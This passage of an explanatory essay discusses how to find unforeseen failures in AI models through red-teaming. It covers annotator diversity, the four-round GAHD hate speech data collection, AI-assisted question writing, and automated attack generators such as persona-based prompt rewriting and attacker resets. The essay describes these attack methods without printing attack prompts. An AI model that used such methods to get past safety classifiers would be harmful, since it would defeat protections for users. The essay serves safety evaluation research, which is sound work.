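*STAR* also tested whether attacks on a group succeed more often when members of that group write them. Members wrote half of the attacks on each group and outsiders wrote the rest. Members were not significantly more successful, though the success rates can't show whether members and outsiders found different failures. Background made more difference when people judged the results. People from the targeted group said that 50% of the hate speech conversations broke the rule, compared with 41% for other people. A more varied team may therefore recognise failures that others would miss, even if its attacks succeed no more often.

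More writers help only if they think differently. If each writer independently has a 2% chance of thinking of a particular unusual question, the chance that at least one of them does is 18% with ten writers and 87% with 100. Most of that gain can be lost if the writers copy from shared instructions.

### Four rounds with a new source of ideas each time

Developers can also give the same writers new material to work from. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider did this in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) to build GAHD, a set of 10,996 examples for training German hate speech classifiers. The researchers retrained the target model, a classifier with about 335 million parameters, after each of four rounds. They hired seven students and university staff who knew some computational linguistics to work as annotators for 30 hours each. Two more annotators joined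 for the last round.

In the first round, the annotators had no help and wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier. They succeeded with 41.3% of their examples.

In the second round, a program translated English examples from an earlier adversarial project into German and selected those where the classifier's label differed from the original. The annotators accepted 3,996 of these and wrote 138 examples of their own, many presumably inspired by what they had just read. This round therefore relied on the beliefs of the people who had written the English examples.

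In the third round, the researchers needed hardly any theory of where the classifier failed. They ran it on a million sentences from German newspapers, and it flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so the researchers expected nearly all the flags to be false alarms. Annotators checked 3,227 of the flagged sentences, starting with those the classifier was most confident about, and only 48 were ultimately labeled hate speech.

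In the fourth round, each annotator received about 300 earlier examples that the classifier had labelled wrongly or with low confidence. Annotators had to edit each one so that its correct label changed, for instance by turning an insult into a criticism of the insult. The classifier mislabelled 37.8% of the edited examples.

To compare the rounds fairly, the researchers added 800 examples from each to the original training data, and then 800 drawn from all four. The last column of the table shows how the additions changed accuracy on HateCheck, a separate test that covers many specific kinds of hateful and harmless text. The classifier scored 76.8% before any additions.

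| Round | Source of ideas | Examples in GAHD | Change from adding 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The annotators alone | 2,175 | +2.8 points |
| 2 | Translated English examples | 4,134 | +1.2 points |
| 3 | Newspaper sentences | 3,227 | −2.1 points |
| 4 | Edits of difficult examples | 1,460 | +1.3 points |
| All four | A mixture | 10,996 | +9.8 points |

The mixture did far better than any single round. Its better balance of labels may be one reason, since 74% of the second round's examples were hate speech and almost none of the third's were. Variety probably mattered as well, because the first round was also well balanced, at 46% hate speech, and gained only 2.8 points. On sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, accuracy rose by between 3 and 37 points with examples from a single round and by 53 points with the mixture.

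The same mixture that brought the improvement also lowered accuracy on hate speech phrased as a question by 26 points, though training on all of GAHD reduced that loss to 7. The study also had no parallel group that wrote without help for all four rounds, and the annotators faced a different classifier each round. HateCheck is a list of failure types that people drew up beforehand (Röttger worked on both projects), so it can't show whether GAHD fixed failures that nobody had listed.

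The newspaper method could help find hallucinations wherever a large source contains the right answers. A program could pick random pairs of stations from a timetable, ask a model for each route, and check the replies against the timetable. This could reveal that models mishandle connections even if nobody had suspected it, although someone would still have to choose railways as the subject. The method would also share a weakness of the newspaper round, which could find harmless sentences that the classifier flagged but almost none of the hate speech that it missed.

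### Suggestions from a writing assistant

In *Models in the Loop*, crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. In most of the 20 versions of the task, an AI model suggested questions that the workers could accept, edit or ignore. Some of these models were trained on ordinary questions, and others on questions that earlier workers had written to fool a model. In some versions, the model also suggested answers. The researchers collected 2,000 valid examples in each version.

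The table covers the versions in which workers tried to fool a model. The last column shows how a new model trained on those 2,000 examples scored on a collection of outside datasets.

| Help | Seconds per example | Valid examples that fooled the model | Minutes per valid failure | Score on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 81 | 58.8 |
| Suggested questions (9 versions) | 53.6–72.1 | 2.3–6.3% | 21–58 | 54.5–58.4 |
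| Suggested questions and answers (6 versions) | 38.5–57.6 | 2.9–9.5% | 11–37 | 55.2–56.4 |

When the assistant suggested only questions, the gains in speed were "not as clear cut" as in ordinary question writing, and these workers were slower than unaided workers in six of the nine versions. But they fooled the model more often, so each valid failure took less time. Suggested answers also made workers faster.

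The last column is less encouraging about finding unforeseen failures. In all 15 versions, models trained on assisted examples did worse on the outside datasets than those trained on unassisted examples, though some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. The best results came on tests that resembled the assistant's training data. On questions that earlier workers had written to fool BERT, the model's score rose from 34.2 with unassisted examples to 40.3 when the assistant had been trained on adversarial questions, including some of that kind. The assistant seems to have passed on the earlier workers' ideas about what fools a model, which helped where those ideas applied.

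### Does automation remove folk theories?

A program that writes its own prompts can try far more of them than a person can, but its search may still reflect people's folk theories. People choose its starting prompts, its categories, its measure of variety and its judge, or take them from models trained on human text.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these choices in one system. Earlier methods of this type rewrote starting prompts to fit preset risk categories and attack styles. Deng and colleagues added personas, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, and had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt as that person might. They started with up to 150 prompts from HarmBench, and GPT-4o also judged whether the attacks worked. The personas raised the attack success rate while keeping the prompts varied. But a persona is a guess about how a certain kind of person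 would write, and here either the researchers or GPT-4o made that guess.

Rewarding variety doesn't solve the problem by itself, because somebody has to define variety. *RedTopic* notes that an earlier method rewarded differences in words and sentences but still produced prompts on a narrow range of topics. A program rewarded that way could ask where to change trains in a thousand wordings. *RedTopic* instead compares topics, using a model that turns each prompt into numbers representing its meaning. Two prompts count as different only if that model places them far apart.

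In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that even methods designed to seek variety tend to settle on a few easy kinds of failure. They trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacking model to its starting state so that it had to search again. Against a target trained on the best earlier method's attacks, 31% of the new method's attacks still succeeded. Against a target trained on the new method's attacks, 0.07% of the earlier method's succeeded. This result is much better than in the 2026 experiments where updating the target only delayed the narrowing, perhaps because Yun and colleagues also reset the attacker. They used small open models with at most 7 billion parameters.

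The reward in that study came from a safety classifier with a fixed list of harms. A prompt that led the target to invent a railway connection would have received no reward, however unusual the prompt was. A judge that checked for false statements might also miss such inventions if it made the same mistakes as the target.

Comparisons between people and programs mostly measure how often each succeeds at a set task. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates on most challenges. They were generally better at systematic exploration and pattern matching, while people sometimes did better when a challenge called for creative reasoning or a new approach. But each challenge had a preset goal, so the results compare success at reaching known kinds of failure and are only indirect evidence about who would find failures that nobody had thought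 to look for.

A study of public debate gives a rough idea of what automated searches might miss. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the arguments of human writers with those of five language models that the researchers had prompted to give varied answers. Together, the models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. If red-teaming works in the same way, programs will reproduce common theories of failure well and miss about a third of the unusual ones. The models also made many arguments that no person in the study had made, so they weren't merely a poorer version of the human writers. (Arguing a case is a different task from finding errors, so this is only an analogy.)

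Automation may help people most as a source of ideas. When 11 industry practitioners used an interactive version of Deng and colleagues' system, its suggestions led them to try directions they would not have thought of themselves, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. Lack of trust is a separate obstacle. Of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

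Comparing the failures found by people and by programs gives another way to estimate how many types both have missed. Suppose people find 60 types of failure, a program finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The program has found half of the people's types, so if the two searches are independent, it has probably found about half of all types, which puts the total at about 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. But a program that was trained on people's writing about AI failures will tend to find the same types as people do. If the overlap were 45, the same calculation would put the total at about 67 and leave only about two types to find, even if the true number were still 100.
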